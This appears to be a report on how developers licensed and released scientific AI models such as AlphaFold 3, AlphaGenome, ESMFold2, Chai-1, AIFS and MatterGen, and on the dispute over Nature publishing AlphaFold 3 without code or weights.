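The lab could mistakenly offer the file for commercial use when depositing it in a public archive. ModelArchive's *Terms of use* place structural models under CC BY-SA 4.0, which permits commercial use, unless the entry states otherwise. The lab cannot give companies that right, so it must override the default and attach Google's output terms. It should take the same care with a journal that publishes whole articles under CC BY.

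The terms are less clear about what a company may do with the paper. Its chemists may read it, but they may not load the structure file into their drug-design software, because the output is available only for non-commercial use. If they learn from a figure which part of the protein a drug should touch, and then test their own molecules in the laboratory without using the file, Google's key terms don't settle whether that is commercial use of an AlphaFold 3 output or just learning from a published paper. Google could argue that it is commercial use if it applied a definition like the one for AlphaGenome, which covers descriptions as well as data. Companies could then read a scientific finding but not act on it, which would be a strange outcome.

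#### A company sponsors the next stage

If a pharmaceutical company reads the paper and offers to fund the next two years of work, the AlphaFold 3 terms don't prohibit the funding in itself. Whether they permit the arrangement depends largely on what the company gets in return.

If the company pays the lab to test the company's own molecules against the target, the lab may not use AlphaFold 3 for the work, because it is research on behalf of a commercial organisation, even if the scientists work at a university. The lab can probably go on using the model if the company only donates money to the department, without choosing the project or receiving any rights to the results, because the research is still the lab's own.

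Most sponsorship falls between these extremes. The company might let the professor choose the experiments but ask to see the results early, or ask for the first chance to license any invention. The company is paying because it hopes to develop a drug, and that may be enough to connect the work with commercial activities, even if the professor could argue that the research is still academic. The AlphaGenome terms specifically forbid any use that would give a company rights in the predictions or anything derived from them. An option to license an invention based on a prediction would come very close to that. Google's key terms for AlphaFold 3 don't mention such options.

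EvolutionaryScale addresses sponsorship more directly for people who use its models through its API. The definition of non-commercial purposes in its *Terms of Use* specifically mentions company-sponsored research and the patenting or licensing of outputs in connection with drug development. It lists both alongside selling outputs as a service, which the community licence classes as commercial. A university lawyer could apply that rule more easily than AlphaFold 3's terms, which require a judgement about how closely the sponsor is involved. Monash advises researchers to seek legal advice if a project "has, or may have, commercial interests", and this project clearly qualifies.

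The restrictions apply to outputs as well as weights, so the lab cannot avoid them by making all its predictions before the sponsor's money arrives. Taking an old structure into the sponsored project is a new use of it. It would be safer to predict the structure again with a permissively licensed model and keep the AlphaFold 3 files out of the sponsored work.

#### The professor founds a start-up

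If the professor founds a company to develop the drug while keeping the university post, the company is a commercial organisation from the start. It can't apply for the AlphaFold 3 weights, use the university's copy or use AlphaFold Server. It also may not use the lab's predicted structures, even though the professor's group made and published them. The professor may still use AlphaFold 3 at the university for research unrelated to the company, but that separation will be hard to demonstrate if the lab and the company are working on the same protein.

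The hardest question in this example is what the start-up may take from the lab's earlier work. Suppose the lab used its predictions to choose 50 molecules, tested them at the bench and found one that blocks the protein. The university wants to license this molecule to the start-up. The molecule is a physical substance, and the lab's evidence that it works comes from experiments, but the lab might never have tested it without AlphaFold 3. Under EvolutionaryScale's definition, a molecule derived from an output is itself restricted. Google's key terms for AlphaFold 3 contain no such explicit rule, so the university could argue that the molecule is unrestricted, while Google could argue that the lab used the predictions in connection with a commercial activity. The university's case would be stronger if the lab had picked the molecules before anyone planned a company.

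Experiments don't necessarily remove the doubt. A model licence normally couldn't restrict the X-ray structure of the protein that the start-up wants, but crystallographers often use a predicted structure as a starting point for interpreting their X-ray data. If the lab did this with an AlphaFold 3 prediction, someone could argue that the experimental structure is partly derived from it, even though the final atomic positions have to fit the measurements.

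The start-up can still use some material without Google's permission. It may run AlphaFold 3's inference code with other weights, and it may take the structure of the protein alone from the public AlphaFold Protein Structure Database. The database's *License Disclaimer* warns that Google and EMBL-EBI do not guarantee that using the data won't infringe other people's rights, but this is a standard caution. That structure won't show the drug bound to the protein, which is what the start-up most needs to see. To see that, it has to run an experiment or use a co-folding model that is open to companies.

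## How other developers released their science models

A start-up that isn't allowed to use AlphaFold 3 can choose from several other co-folding models, because their developers released them on different terms. Terms vary just as much in genomics, weather forecasting and materials science. Google DeepMind has also varied its policy. It released its next big biology model, AlphaGenome, in stages, and gave outsiders more of it than they have had of AlphaFold 3.

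### AlphaGenome

AlphaGenome takes a DNA sequence up to a million letters long and predicts how cells use it, for example which genes they switch on and how strongly. Geneticists use it mainly to study variants, the small differences between one person's DNA and another's. They run the model on the ordinary sequence and again with one letter changed. The difference between the two predictions estimates the variant's effect.

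Google DeepMind first offered AlphaGenome in June 2025, through an API for non-commercial research. By January 2026, more than 3,000 scientists had used the API, which was handling about a million requests a day, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Google licenses the small program that connects users to the API under Apache 2.0, so someone who checks only that licence file could mistake the model itself for open source. Google DeepMind's *Exploring the genome with AlphaGenome* recommends the API for small and medium-sized analyses that need thousands of predictions, and warns that query rates vary with demand.

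On 28 January 2026 SiliconANGLE reported that Google DeepMind had "open-sourced" AlphaGenome. The label was correct only for the inference code, because the weights were limited to non-commercial use. The same is now true of AlphaFold 3. Outsiders got AlphaGenome's code and weights when the *Nature* paper came out, whereas they had to wait six months for AlphaFold 3's.

Getting the weights is also quicker than with AlphaFold 3. Users log in to Hugging Face, fill in a few fields and accept the terms, and the site processes the request immediately.

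Google DeepMind also published the data it used to train, tune and test AlphaGenome, except for measurements from GTEx, a large collection of data on gene activity in human tissues. Licensing restrictions kept it from including them. The files still contain their column headings and the matching positions in the genome, so a laboratory with its own access to GTEx can add the measurements back.

With this data, another group could try to retrain AlphaGenome. The group would probably have to write some of the training software, because Google DeepMind describes the released software as inference code. It would also need a lot of hardware, since Google DeepMind used 256 of its own TPU chips for the main training run and 64 Nvidia H100 processors for a second stage. Under the Model Openness Framework, AlphaGenome is a more complete release than AlphaFold 3, but its restricted weights still exclude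 it from all three classes.

In September 2026 Google DeepMind added a third kind of access, AlphaGenome Atlas, a free website for academic research. It contains predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes to the human genome. Scientists could hardly have produced these through the API, because 9 billion separate requests would have taken almost 25 years at January's rate of a million a day from all users combined.

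### AlphaGenome 2

Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) announced AlphaGenome's successor in *AlphaGenome 2* on 11 November, and Google DeepMind again released the model first through an API. The first AlphaGenome was trained on measurements that mix many cells, and it has difficulty distinguishing closely related cell types. With AlphaGenome 2, the user names a tissue or cell type, or supplies gene-activity measurements from their own cells, and the model predicts how that kind of cell reads the DNA.

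Google DeepMind tested AlphaGenome 2 and the first AlphaGenome on variants that affect gene activity in particular types of immune cell. At a threshold where 90% of the variants it picked were correct, AlphaGenome 2 found 30% of the causal variants. The first model found 16%, even after extra training on single-cell data. These figures come from *AlphaGenome 2 출시* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the launch.

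According to Park, the API is free for non-commercial research, companies can use it only through a private preview, and Google DeepMind plans to release the source code and weights after a journal publishes the paper. Toolome's *AlphaGenome 2*, an entry in a directory of biology software, also lists the weights as unreleased. It calls the terms for commercial use "unclear" because its editors could not confirm them with a primary source. If Google DeepMind repeats the timetable of the first model, the weights will follow the API by about seven months, though this depends on the journal.

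API-only access is a bigger drawback for this model than for the first, because scientists who want predictions for their own cells have to send Google the measurements, up to 256 cells per request. A hospital may not be allowed to send patient data. If the model were downloadable, the hospital could run it on its own computers.

Toolome also lists a ban on training other models on the API's outputs. Google DeepMind has used this technique itself. *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* (Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues) describes training eight "teacher" models and then a single "student" that learned to reproduce their average predictions.

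That technical report is 78 pages long and gives other developers a good deal to work with. For example, it explains how the model takes the cell type into account. The model turns the chosen cell type into a list of 256 numbers and uses them to calculate a scale and an offset for each channel of the network. It then replaces each internal value *x* with scale × *x* + offset. The report includes pseudocode for this step and describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind varied where in the network it made the adjustment. Making it only near the output hardly helped, and most of the improvement came from making it in the earlier layers. A rival could use that finding without access to the weights.

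### IsoDDE

Isomorphic Labs announced its latest system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), on 10 February 2026. It published a 27-page technical report but kept the method secret. Outsiders cannot download the system, and there is no public server or API. The company uses it every day in its own drug programmes and has built other versions for uses including its work with pharmaceutical partners.

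Isomorphic Labs (2026) made four main claims:

- **Drugs bound to proteins.** On the hardest cases in Runs N' Poses, a public benchmark, IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3. The benchmark sorts its cases by how closely they resemble known structures, and the hardest are those least like anything in the training data.
- **Antibodies.** On 334 antibodies bound to their targets, IsoDDE produced 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2, an openly licensed co-folding model.
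- **Binding strength.** IsoDDE beat all other deep-learning methods on three public benchmarks. It could also outperform slower methods based on physics, which need an experimental structure to start from.
- **Binding sites.** Given only the sequence of cereblon, a protein that helps cells dispose of damaged proteins, IsoDDE located both the site that chemists had known for years and one that experimenters had only just discovered.

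IsoDDE's 19.8-fold lead over Boltz-2 is so large partly because Boltz-2 did very badly on this test. No model can get more than 100% of the cases right, so Boltz-2 got about 5% at most. The two ratios also imply that AlphaFold 3 did between eight and nine times as well as Boltz-2. All these figures come from a competitor of Boltz-2 and apply to a strict standard of accuracy on one difficult type of problem.

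Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who works on open versions of AlphaFold, called Isomorphic's IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, but added that "we know nothing of the details". Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, said that the models were "profoundly different" from other efforts and attributed the progress to computing power, data and algorithms, but the company has no plans to reveal more.

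The biggest open question is how much of the improvement comes from data that nobody else has. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, pointed out that Isomorphic had long tried to get access to drug companies' private structures. Isomorphic told Scientific American that its data strategy includes public data, synthetic data and sources it will try to license. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubted that private data had been essential, because his team was still making gains with public data.

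Corso has an interest in believing that an open project can catch up, but he also has relevant experience. It matters a great deal to his team and others like it whether Isomorphic's improvement came from a better algorithm or from private data. They might find a better algorithm themselves, but ingenuity would not get them a drug company's unpublished structures. Isomorphic could settle the question by describing its training data, even if it kept the weights private.

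Isomorphic has also built versions of IsoDDE that use different data from the version in the report, so the published scores may not apply to the system its partners benefit from. Because the company published the report itself, it didn't have to satisfy a journal editor and avoided the kind of protest that followed AlphaFold 3's publication in *Nature*.

### The ESM models under three owners

The ESM protein models have had three owners since 2022, and each released them on different terms. They are language models, which learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Alex Rives led the work throughout, so ESM is an unusual case in which a reader can compare different owners' release terms under the same leader.

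The first owner was Meta, which released ESM-2 and the structure predictor ESMFold in 2022 under the permissive MIT licence.

Rives and several colleagues then left to found EvolutionaryScale, a start-up that needed income from its models. In June 2024 it released only the smallest version of ESM3 for download, under the non-commercial licence that also bans drug discovery, and offered the larger versions through an API. That December it released a second model, ESM Cambrian (ESMC), in three sizes, with tighter restrictions on the larger, more capable versions. The smallest, with 300 million parameters, had an open licence. The 600-million-parameter version's weights had a non-commercial licence, and scientists could use the largest, with 6 billion parameters, only through hosted services.

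EvolutionaryScale joined Biohub, a biomedical research institute founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, in 2025. On 27 May 2026 Biohub (2026) announced ESMFold2, which predicts protein structures using what ESMC has learned about sequences. *A world model of protein biology*, Biohub's documentation for the code, lists the new models, including the 6-billion-parameter ESMC, under the MIT licence, so any drug company may now use them. Biohub documents ESM3 separately, so the old restrictions on ESM-3 Open may still apply.

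Biohub gave away models with obvious commercial value. Its researchers used ESMFold2 to design small proteins that attach to five targets in cancer and immunology, including PD-L1, which some tumours use to hide from the immune system. In the laboratory, 36% to 88% of the compact designs attached, depending on the target, as did 15% to 29% of the designs based on antibodies. Biohub says the computer search took days. It is also releasing the design system.

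Biohub reports that ESMFold2 beats AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins bind to each other and how antibodies bind to their targets. Sergey Ovchinnikov, a computational biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found the results impressive but not very surprising (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*). He noted that Biohub hadn't compared ESMFold2 directly with some strong open-source rivals. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University wanted to know how well it predicts proteins unlike any already known, which he can test himself because the weights are public. His team had found the first ESMFold weak at this.

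ESMFold2 has an open-source licence, and Biohub lists the source code, weights, design system and ESM Atlas, a collection of 1.1 billion predicted structures, as part of the release. Biohub does not mention the training code, which the Open Source AI Definition requires. "Permissively licensed open weights" is therefore a safer description than "fully open source", the term Callaway and Naddaf use.

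Biohub assessed the risks of misuse before the release. Its website blocks certain keywords and the sequences of controlled pathogens and toxins, though researchers with a good reason can apply for an exemption. These filters don't affect people who download the weights and run them on their own computers.

Ownership seems to explain much of the history of the ESM models. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up that had to earn money from the models, restricted them, and an institute with a philanthropic endowment later dropped the restrictions. But the market had also changed. By May 2026 companies could already choose from several free co-folding models, so EvolutionaryScale might have struggled to keep charging for access even if it had stayed independent.

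### Chai-1

Chai Discovery, a start-up in San Francisco, loosened its terms without changing owner. It released the co-folding model Chai-1 in September 2024, two months before academics could get the weights of AlphaFold 3. Anyone could use the model for free on Chai's web server, even for drug discovery, but the downloadable code and weights were for non-commercial use only. Companies therefore had to send their molecules to Chai's computers to use the model, which drug companies are often reluctant to do.

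Within months Chai moved the code and weights to Apache 2.0, which removed that problem. In June 2025 it announced its next model, Chai-2, which designs new antibodies, but it offered access to selected partners instead of publishing the weights.

This is a reasonable strategy for a company that wants to sell drug design. Several groups were building models that predict structures, so Chai gave up little by opening Chai-1, and scientists who used it got to know the company. A model that designs promising antibodies is rarer, and drug companies will pay for its designs.

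### Weather forecasting

Weather models make a useful comparison because the best training data is public and a forecast can be checked within days. An AI weather model predicts the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its recent state. It then uses that prediction as the input for the next one, and repeats this until the forecast covers ten days or more.

Google DeepMind published GraphCast in *Science* in November 2023, and released its code under Apache 2.0 and its weights under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. Anyone could download the weights without applying, but a company couldn't use them to sell forecasts. In December 2024 it released the code and weights of GenCast, which produces a range of possible forecasts to show how uncertain the weather is. Those weights were also limited to non-commercial use.

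Google took a more commercial approach with WeatherNext 2 in November 2025. It offered forecasts through its data services and early access to the model through Google Cloud, but no weights to download. Companies can use these services, but meteorologists who want to study the model's behaviour can do so only in the ways Google allows.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, built its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). AIFS competed with GraphCast, which Google DeepMind had trained on ECMWF's historical weather data. ECMWF also ran GraphCast itself and published the forecasts beside those of its conventional system. It could do this because Google DeepMind had released GraphCast's weights.

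ECMWF began using AIFS for its official forecasts in February 2025 and in July added a version that produces a range of forecasts. It published the weights under CC BY 4.0 and the software for training such models under Apache 2.0. National weather services can therefore train a version for their own region, and companies can sell forecasts based on AIFS.

ECMWF's funding helps explain these generous terms. Its member states pay for most of its work, so it could afford to give up the income from charging for data. National weather services in those states also benefit directly if others improve the model. Public ownership doesn't fully explain the terms, because ECMWF used to charge companies for much of its real-time data and completed its move to open data only in October 2025.

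### New materials

Google DeepMind and Microsoft both built models to find new crystals, which could be useful in batteries, solar cells or computer chips, but the two companies released nearly opposite parts of their work.

Google DeepMind's GNoME estimates whether a proposed crystal would be stable. In November 2023 the company announced that it had used GNoME to find 2.2 million new crystal structures, and it published about 380,000 of the most stable ones under CC BY-NC 4.0. It also released code that defines the model, but not the trained weights, so materials scientists could look through the list but couldn't use GNoME to assess their own crystals.

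Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the published list of structures in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. They didn't need the model's weights for this check because they were judging the crystals rather than the model.

Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals that should have a property the scientist specifies, such as stiffness or magnetism. Microsoft released the code, weights and training data under permissive terms, including the MIT licence for the code, when the MatterGen paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2025. A battery company may adapt MatterGen to its own needs and keep the results.

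The models' purposes explain part of the difference. Most users of GNoME want its list of stable crystals, while MatterGen's users want a material with a particular property and have to run the model. But this doesn't explain why Google DeepMind barred companies from using its list while Microsoft let them use everything. Neither company's main business is selling materials, and Google and Microsoft both sell cloud computing, which MatterGen's users may need.

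### The releases compared

The table covers these models and the others mentioned in this report. Boltz, OpenFold3 and Protenix are openly licensed models from other groups, with designs based on AlphaFold 3's. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute, is a language model for DNA. The last column applies to each trained model, not its code.

| Model | Developer | Release | What outsiders can get | May companies use the trained model? |
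| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold 2 | Google DeepMind | July 2021 | Inference code, weights, database of predictions | Yes, CC BY 4.0 (at first non-commercial) |
| AlphaFold 3 | Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs | Server May 2024, code and weights November 2024 | Server, inference code, weights on application | No |
| AlphaGenome | Google DeepMind | API June 2025, code and weights January 2026 | API, inference code, weights after accepting terms, most training data | No |
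| AlphaGenome 2 | Google DeepMind | November 2026 | API, technical report | Only in a private preview |
| IsoDDE | Isomorphic Labs | February 2026 | Technical report | No public access |
| GraphCast and GenCast | Google DeepMind | 2023 and 2024 | Code, weights | No |
| WeatherNext 2 | Google | November 2025 | Forecasts, early access through the cloud | Only through Google's services |
| GNoME | Google DeepMind | November 2023 | Predicted crystals, code without trained weights | No, and the crystal data is non-commercial |
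| ESM-2 and ESMFold | Meta | 2022 | Code, weights | Yes, MIT |
| ESM-3 Open | EvolutionaryScale (start-up) | June 2024 | Code, weights | No |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery (start-up) | September 2024 | Server, inference code, weights | Yes, Apache 2.0 (at first only on the server) |
| Chai-2 | Chai Discovery (start-up) | June 2025 | Technical report | Selected partners |
| Protenix | ByteDance | 2024 | Code, weights | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
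| MatterGen | Microsoft | January 2025 | Code, weights, training data | Yes, MIT |
| ESMC and ESMFold2 | Biohub (non-profit) | May 2026 | Code, weights, database of predictions | Yes, MIT |
| Boltz-1 and Boltz-2 | Academics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 2024 and 2025 | Code, weights | Yes, MIT |
| OpenFold3 | Consortium of academics and companies | Preview October 2025 | Code, weights | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
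| Evo 2 | Arc Institute (non-profit) | February 2025 | Training and inference code, weights, training data | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
| AIFS | ECMWF (intergovernmental) | 2025 | Training and inference code, weights, forecasts | Yes, CC BY 4.0 |

Companies may use the weights of all five releases from universities, non-profits, public bodies and consortia, and of four of the six from companies outside the Google group (Google DeepMind, Google and Isomorphic Labs). Whether a developer is a company therefore doesn't fully explain whether it restricts commercial use. Of the Google group's eight releases, only AlphaFold 2 has weights that any company may download and use.

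Commercial interests explain some of the differences between companies. Isomorphic and Chai hope to earn money from drug design, and both have kept their newest systems private. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, earns most of its money from other businesses and gives Protenix away. But Google DeepMind also put non-commercial terms on its crystal data and early weather models, in fields where it had no equivalent of Isomorphic to protect. It may have done so partly out of habit or to keep its options open.

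The timing of restrictions is more consistent. When these developers changed the terms of a model they had already released, they loosened them, as with AlphaFold 2's weights, AlphaFold 3's code and Chai-1. They introduced tighter terms with the next model. Scientists got less of AlphaFold 3 than of AlphaFold 2, and less still of IsoDDE. They also got less of Chai-2 and WeatherNext 2 than of their predecessors. A developer can't easily take back weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so the best time to tighten terms is when it releases a new model. Scientists who rely on an open model can therefore be fairly confident of keeping it, but much less confident of getting its successor.

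The table probably makes the field look more open than it is, because drug companies also train models on their own data for internal use and never publicly announce many of them.

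## The case for requiring code and weights at publication

A company that keeps a model to itself and publishes nothing about it owes other scientists little, and the best-known critics of the AlphaFold 3 release accepted that. They objected because Google DeepMind had published the model in *Nature* while withholding the program, and they blamed the journal at least as much as the company. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

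1. When a journal publishes a paper, it certifies the paper's claims as science.
2. Certification means little unless other scientists can test the claims.
3. Nobody can test a claim about a program without the program, which for an AI model includes the weights.
4. A journal should therefore not publish such a claim until the authors release the program.

### The open letter

Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues (2024) made this case to *Nature*'s editors in the open letter *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They submitted it on 14 May 2024, six days after the AlphaFold 3 paper came out, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*. The ten authors study proteins and drugs at universities and research institutes. More than 1,050 scientists endorsed the letter, over 500 of them before Google DeepMind promised to release the model. The signatories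 included staff of the drug companies Moderna, Sanofi and Genentech.

The letter's writers accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected to a company using "the imprimatur of academic publications without the possibility of reproducing the results". They considered the amount of disclosure "appropriate for an announcement on a company website". In a separate letter that GEN quoted, Anshul Kundaje, a geneticist and computer scientist at Stanford, called the paper "an advertisement and at best a white paper".

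Critics of AlphaFold3's publication without code complained about the server's quota and its fixed list of ligands, and they didn't accept the pseudocode as a substitute for code. Turning it into working code of similar accuracy would take months, and with such limited access to the original, nobody could be sure the copy matched it. James Fraser of the University of California, San Francisco, who co-wrote the complaint, wrote that outsiders could not even reproduce the figures in the AlphaFold3 paper (Fraser, *AlphaFold3 Validation and the Role of Journals*, 2024).

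The letter mentions the lack of "code, or even executables". An executable is a program that people can run but can't easily read, so the letter's authors seem to have cared more about running the model than about studying its source code. Running the model also requires its weights.

Outsiders can sometimes test a model without its code or weights. The organisers of the blind CASP contest tested AlphaFold 2 in 2020 from its predictions alone. AlphaFold 3 went through the same contest in 2024 while it was available only as a server, as Elofsson notes in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*. Google DeepMind also published AlphaFold 3's predictions for PoseBusters, a benchmark of proteins with small molecules bound to them, so anyone could recompute its scores.

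A more defensible version of the argument is that scientists need the program so they can test a model on cases they choose themselves. Contest organisers choose the proteins in a contest, and Google DeepMind chose the benchmark. A chemist who wanted to try the model on a new drug candidate in May 2024 couldn't, even though the paper's most exciting claim was about drugs.

A rule requiring the release of weights would also have to specify which ones. The *Nature* paper *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* reports results from several trained versions of the model. Most analyses used a version trained on structures released before the end of September 2021. For PoseBusters, Google DeepMind trained another version with a cut-off two years earlier, then adapted it to accept information about where a molecule binds. Anyone rerunning all these tests would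 need all three sets of weights.

### Dunbrack's review and *Nature*'s policy

Roland Dunbrack, a professor at Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, co-wrote the letter and was one of the paper's reviewers. By his account, he asked for the code repeatedly during the review and never got it. He told the editors that "publishing the paper without code would be a mistake". He contacted *Nature* several times but was, in Fraser's word, "ghosted", and the journal published a revised version without letting him review it.

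Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, gave Retraction Watch a general statement consistent with this account. She said when authors cannot share code openly, the journal works with them on alternatives such as pseudocode, which reviewers receive.

The letter accused *Nature* of failing to enforce its own policy. In Undark's *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source*, Bryce Johnson, a doctoral student in computer science, pointed out that the journal told authors to make their code "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications". But under the policy, editors would consider any reason for not sharing code, though they could reject a paper if important code was unavailable.

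*Nature* probably didn't break its publication rule, because the policy let the editors make exceptions. The complaint about unequal treatment is harder to answer. Wankowicz and colleagues noted that the journal generally doesn't explain such decisions to readers, so an academic whose paper *Nature* rejects for missing code can't find out why the editors found Google DeepMind's reasons more convincing.

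The critics' case is strongest on the peer review of AlphaFold 3. In early 2018, *Nature* announced that editors at its journals would ask reviewers, case by case, to examine code that was central to a paper's findings, according to Scientifically Sound's *Preparing computer code for peer-review* (2019). AlphaFold 3's code was clearly central. Google DeepMind wanted to protect Isomorphic's business, but that was a much weaker reason to withhold the program from a reviewer than from the public, because reviewers have to keep manuscripts confidential. The company could have let Dunbrack test the program on molecules of his choice, using the company's computers, without handing over any weights.

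### Academic papers without code

Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University told GEN that *Nature* seemed to have a double standard, because it expects academics to provide their source code. One objection is that many academics don't provide it either.

*Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined AI models published in five leading radiology journals in 2022. Of 113 studies that used deep learning, only 13 provided what another hospital would need to run the model. Older studies of other fields found similar problems. *Replicability or reproducibility?*, an article on computational neuroscience, cites a survey in which 6% of 400 algorithms from two top AI conferences came with code. It also describes a test of a 2011 rule at *Science* that required authors to supply data and code on request. Researchers picked 204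 computational papers and requested materials for the 180 that had none online. About a quarter of the authors they contacted never replied, and others asked for reasons or made promises they didn't keep. The researchers obtained materials for 36% of the papers.

Poor compliance is a reason to enforce a rule better, as some journals have done. *PLOS Computational Biology* made code sharing compulsory in March 2021. According to PLOS's *How does mandated code-sharing change peer review?* (2023), the share of its papers with code rose from 53% in 2019 to 87% for papers submitted under the new policy, and later to 96%. Most authors supplied missing code when asked, so the editors did not reject more papers without review.

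The policy doesn't explain the whole rise. The rate had already reached 61% in 2020, before the policy existed, according to *Analytical code sharing practices in biomedical research*. The journal's editors also say that most of their authors already wanted to share. Their experience therefore shows that a journal can get busy academics to share code, but it is much weaker evidence that a journal could persuade a company with a commercial reason to refuse.

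Uploading code doesn't guarantee that it works. Jason Papin, one of the journal's two editors-in-chief, would like the policy to include some measure of reproducibility but worries about the extra work for authors. His colleague Virginia Pitzer says most reviewers now check that the code is there, but only some try to run it.

### Public data and later methods

Another argument, absent from the letter, starts from the training data. According to the AlphaFold 3 paper, all the scientific datasets used to train and evaluate the model are freely available from public sources. The structures came from the Protein Data Bank, which laboratories have been adding to since 1971, largely with public money. Journals helped to fill it by generally refusing to publish a new experimental structure until researchers deposited its atomic coordinates. It seems unfair for a company to train a model on data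 that other scientists had to disclose, and then to publish in the same journals without disclosing the model.

This argument is fairly weak as a claim about what Google DeepMind owed. The Protein Data Bank is released under CC0, so its managers deliberately ask for nothing in return, and a drug company that uses it to design a molecule doesn't have to share the molecule. The argument would also apply to models that nobody writes a paper about, so it doesn't specifically support a rule for journals.

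The history of the archive is more useful as a precedent. Journals imposed a disclosure rule on all of structural biology, and researchers went on publishing. Drug companies, however, kept many of their own structures private to hide their projects from competitors. They would probably have done so under any rule, but their secrecy shows that a journal's requirements apply only to people who want to publish.

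Wankowicz and colleagues put more weight on what other scientists can build with released code. Researchers had extended AlphaFold 2's code to design new proteins and to predict how several proteins fit together. In his review, Dunbrack described further uses that DeepMind itself had not offered, including easier-to-use web servers, bulk predictions and methods for particular types of protein. Google DeepMind's researchers knew of such work, since their paper cites AFsample, a method by Björn Wallner of Linköping University, who signed the letter. AFsample improves predictions of protein complexes by having AlphaFold generate a very large number of candidates.

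AlQuraishi told GEN that after the release of AlphaFold 2, many people studied when it failed and what it had learned. His group built OpenFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that others can train. When the group trained OpenFold only on alpha helices, the spiral sections of proteins, it could still predict the rough geometry of beta sheets, which are flat. This suggests that the model can generalise to shapes absent from its training data.

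The OpenFold team's experiment is a good argument for openness, but it needed more than the usual release of code and weights. DeepMind had released only inference code for AlphaFold 2, so the team had to write its own training code. A journal that wants to make such experiments easy would have to require training code as well.

### Whether companies would stop publishing

*Nature*'s editors defended their decision partly by saying that journals should engage with private companies, which might otherwise not submit their research. If a strict rule drove those companies away, scientists would lose the description of the method as well as the program. That loss would matter, because AlphaFold 3's pseudocode was detailed enough for AlQuraishi's group to start rebuilding the model from it within weeks.

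Fraser called this worry a "canard" because a little pressure from scientists had changed Google DeepMind's plans. But the company already had its *Nature* paper by then, so it had not been forced to choose between releasing the model and going unpublished.

Google DeepMind later showed with AlphaGenome that it can meet a requirement to release code and weights at publication when it wants to, while Isomorphic Labs bypassed journals altogether with IsoDDE. Two cases don't prove much, but they suggest that a strict rule would work for models a company is willing to share anyway, and that journals would lose some of the models it hopes to make money from.

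Companies also give practical reasons for withholding code. In 2020 scientists published a commentary criticising a Google Health study of an AI system that detects breast cancer. They wrote that the code used to train a model is "essential for research reproducibility", according to MIT CSAIL's *Medical AI needs more transparency, reproducibility*. Google replied that releasing its code was not feasible because the code depended too heavily on internal tools and hardware, as VentureBeat reported in *Google's breast cancer-predicting AI research is useless without transparency, critics say*. The commentary's first author, Benjamin Haibe-Kains, signed the AlphaFold letter four years later. Google DeepMind managed to release AlphaFold 3's inference code after six months, so at least some of these problems can be solved with time and effort.

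Johnson had a sensible answer to the fear of losing companies' papers. Google DeepMind could have posted its paper on bioRxiv, a website for preprints (papers that have not yet gone through peer review), and waited to publish in *Nature* until all the materials were ready. Other scientists could have read the method immediately, and the company would have had a reason to release the model quickly. The main drawback is that no editor can insist on a detailed supplement to a preprint, so a company could leave out whatever it liked.

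Johnson would have accepted less than the letter called for, at least if Google DeepMind had been worried about safety. He pointed to AlphaMissense, a model for studying rare genetic diseases that the company published in *Science* in September 2023. The company released the code but withheld parts of the model to prevent unsafe uses. Johnson compared this to handing out a recipe instead of a cake, because researchers can rebuild the model, but doing so takes a lot of time and money.

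This compromise gives up much of the original argument. Someone who rebuilds a model from a recipe tests only the rebuilt version. If it performs worse than the paper reported, they can't easily tell whether the paper was wrong or they made a mistake.

### Journal rules since 2024

*Nature* updated the AlphaFold 3 paper on 27 November 2024, sixteen days after the release. The notice, *Addendum* by Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), is one paragraph long and links to the inference code. It doesn't mention the weights or the need to apply for them.

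*Nature*'s publisher, Springer Nature, still doesn't have the rule the critics wanted. It introduced a common code policy in February 2024, before the dispute, and said journals with existing policies would "see no changes", according to UKSG (2024). *Our Code Policy* requires authors to state what new code they have written and how others can get it, but only "strongly" encourages them to make it public. Confusingly, the same page says that submitting a paper implies that all relevant new code will be freely available to any researcher.

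Springer Nature is firmer about peer review. Reviewers may ask for code when they need it. *Supporting Open Code* (Pastrana, 2026), a presentation by one of the publisher's vice presidents, reports that a growing list of journals, including *Nature* titles, requires authors to submit code for review when it is central to the work. The publisher can also give reviewers private access to the code on a hosted platform with free computing time.

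Under written policy, a reviewer in Dunbrack's position should now get the code. But the letter could already cite a written policy on reviewers' access in 2024, and it didn't help him. Much depends on whether editors insist on reviewers' access. At *Nature Computational Science*, where they do, all 205 research articles published since the journal's launch in 2021 have public code, even though the journal only encourages authors to publish it. Reviewers also have to use their access, and only about 25% of those Springer Nature asked said they had checked the code.

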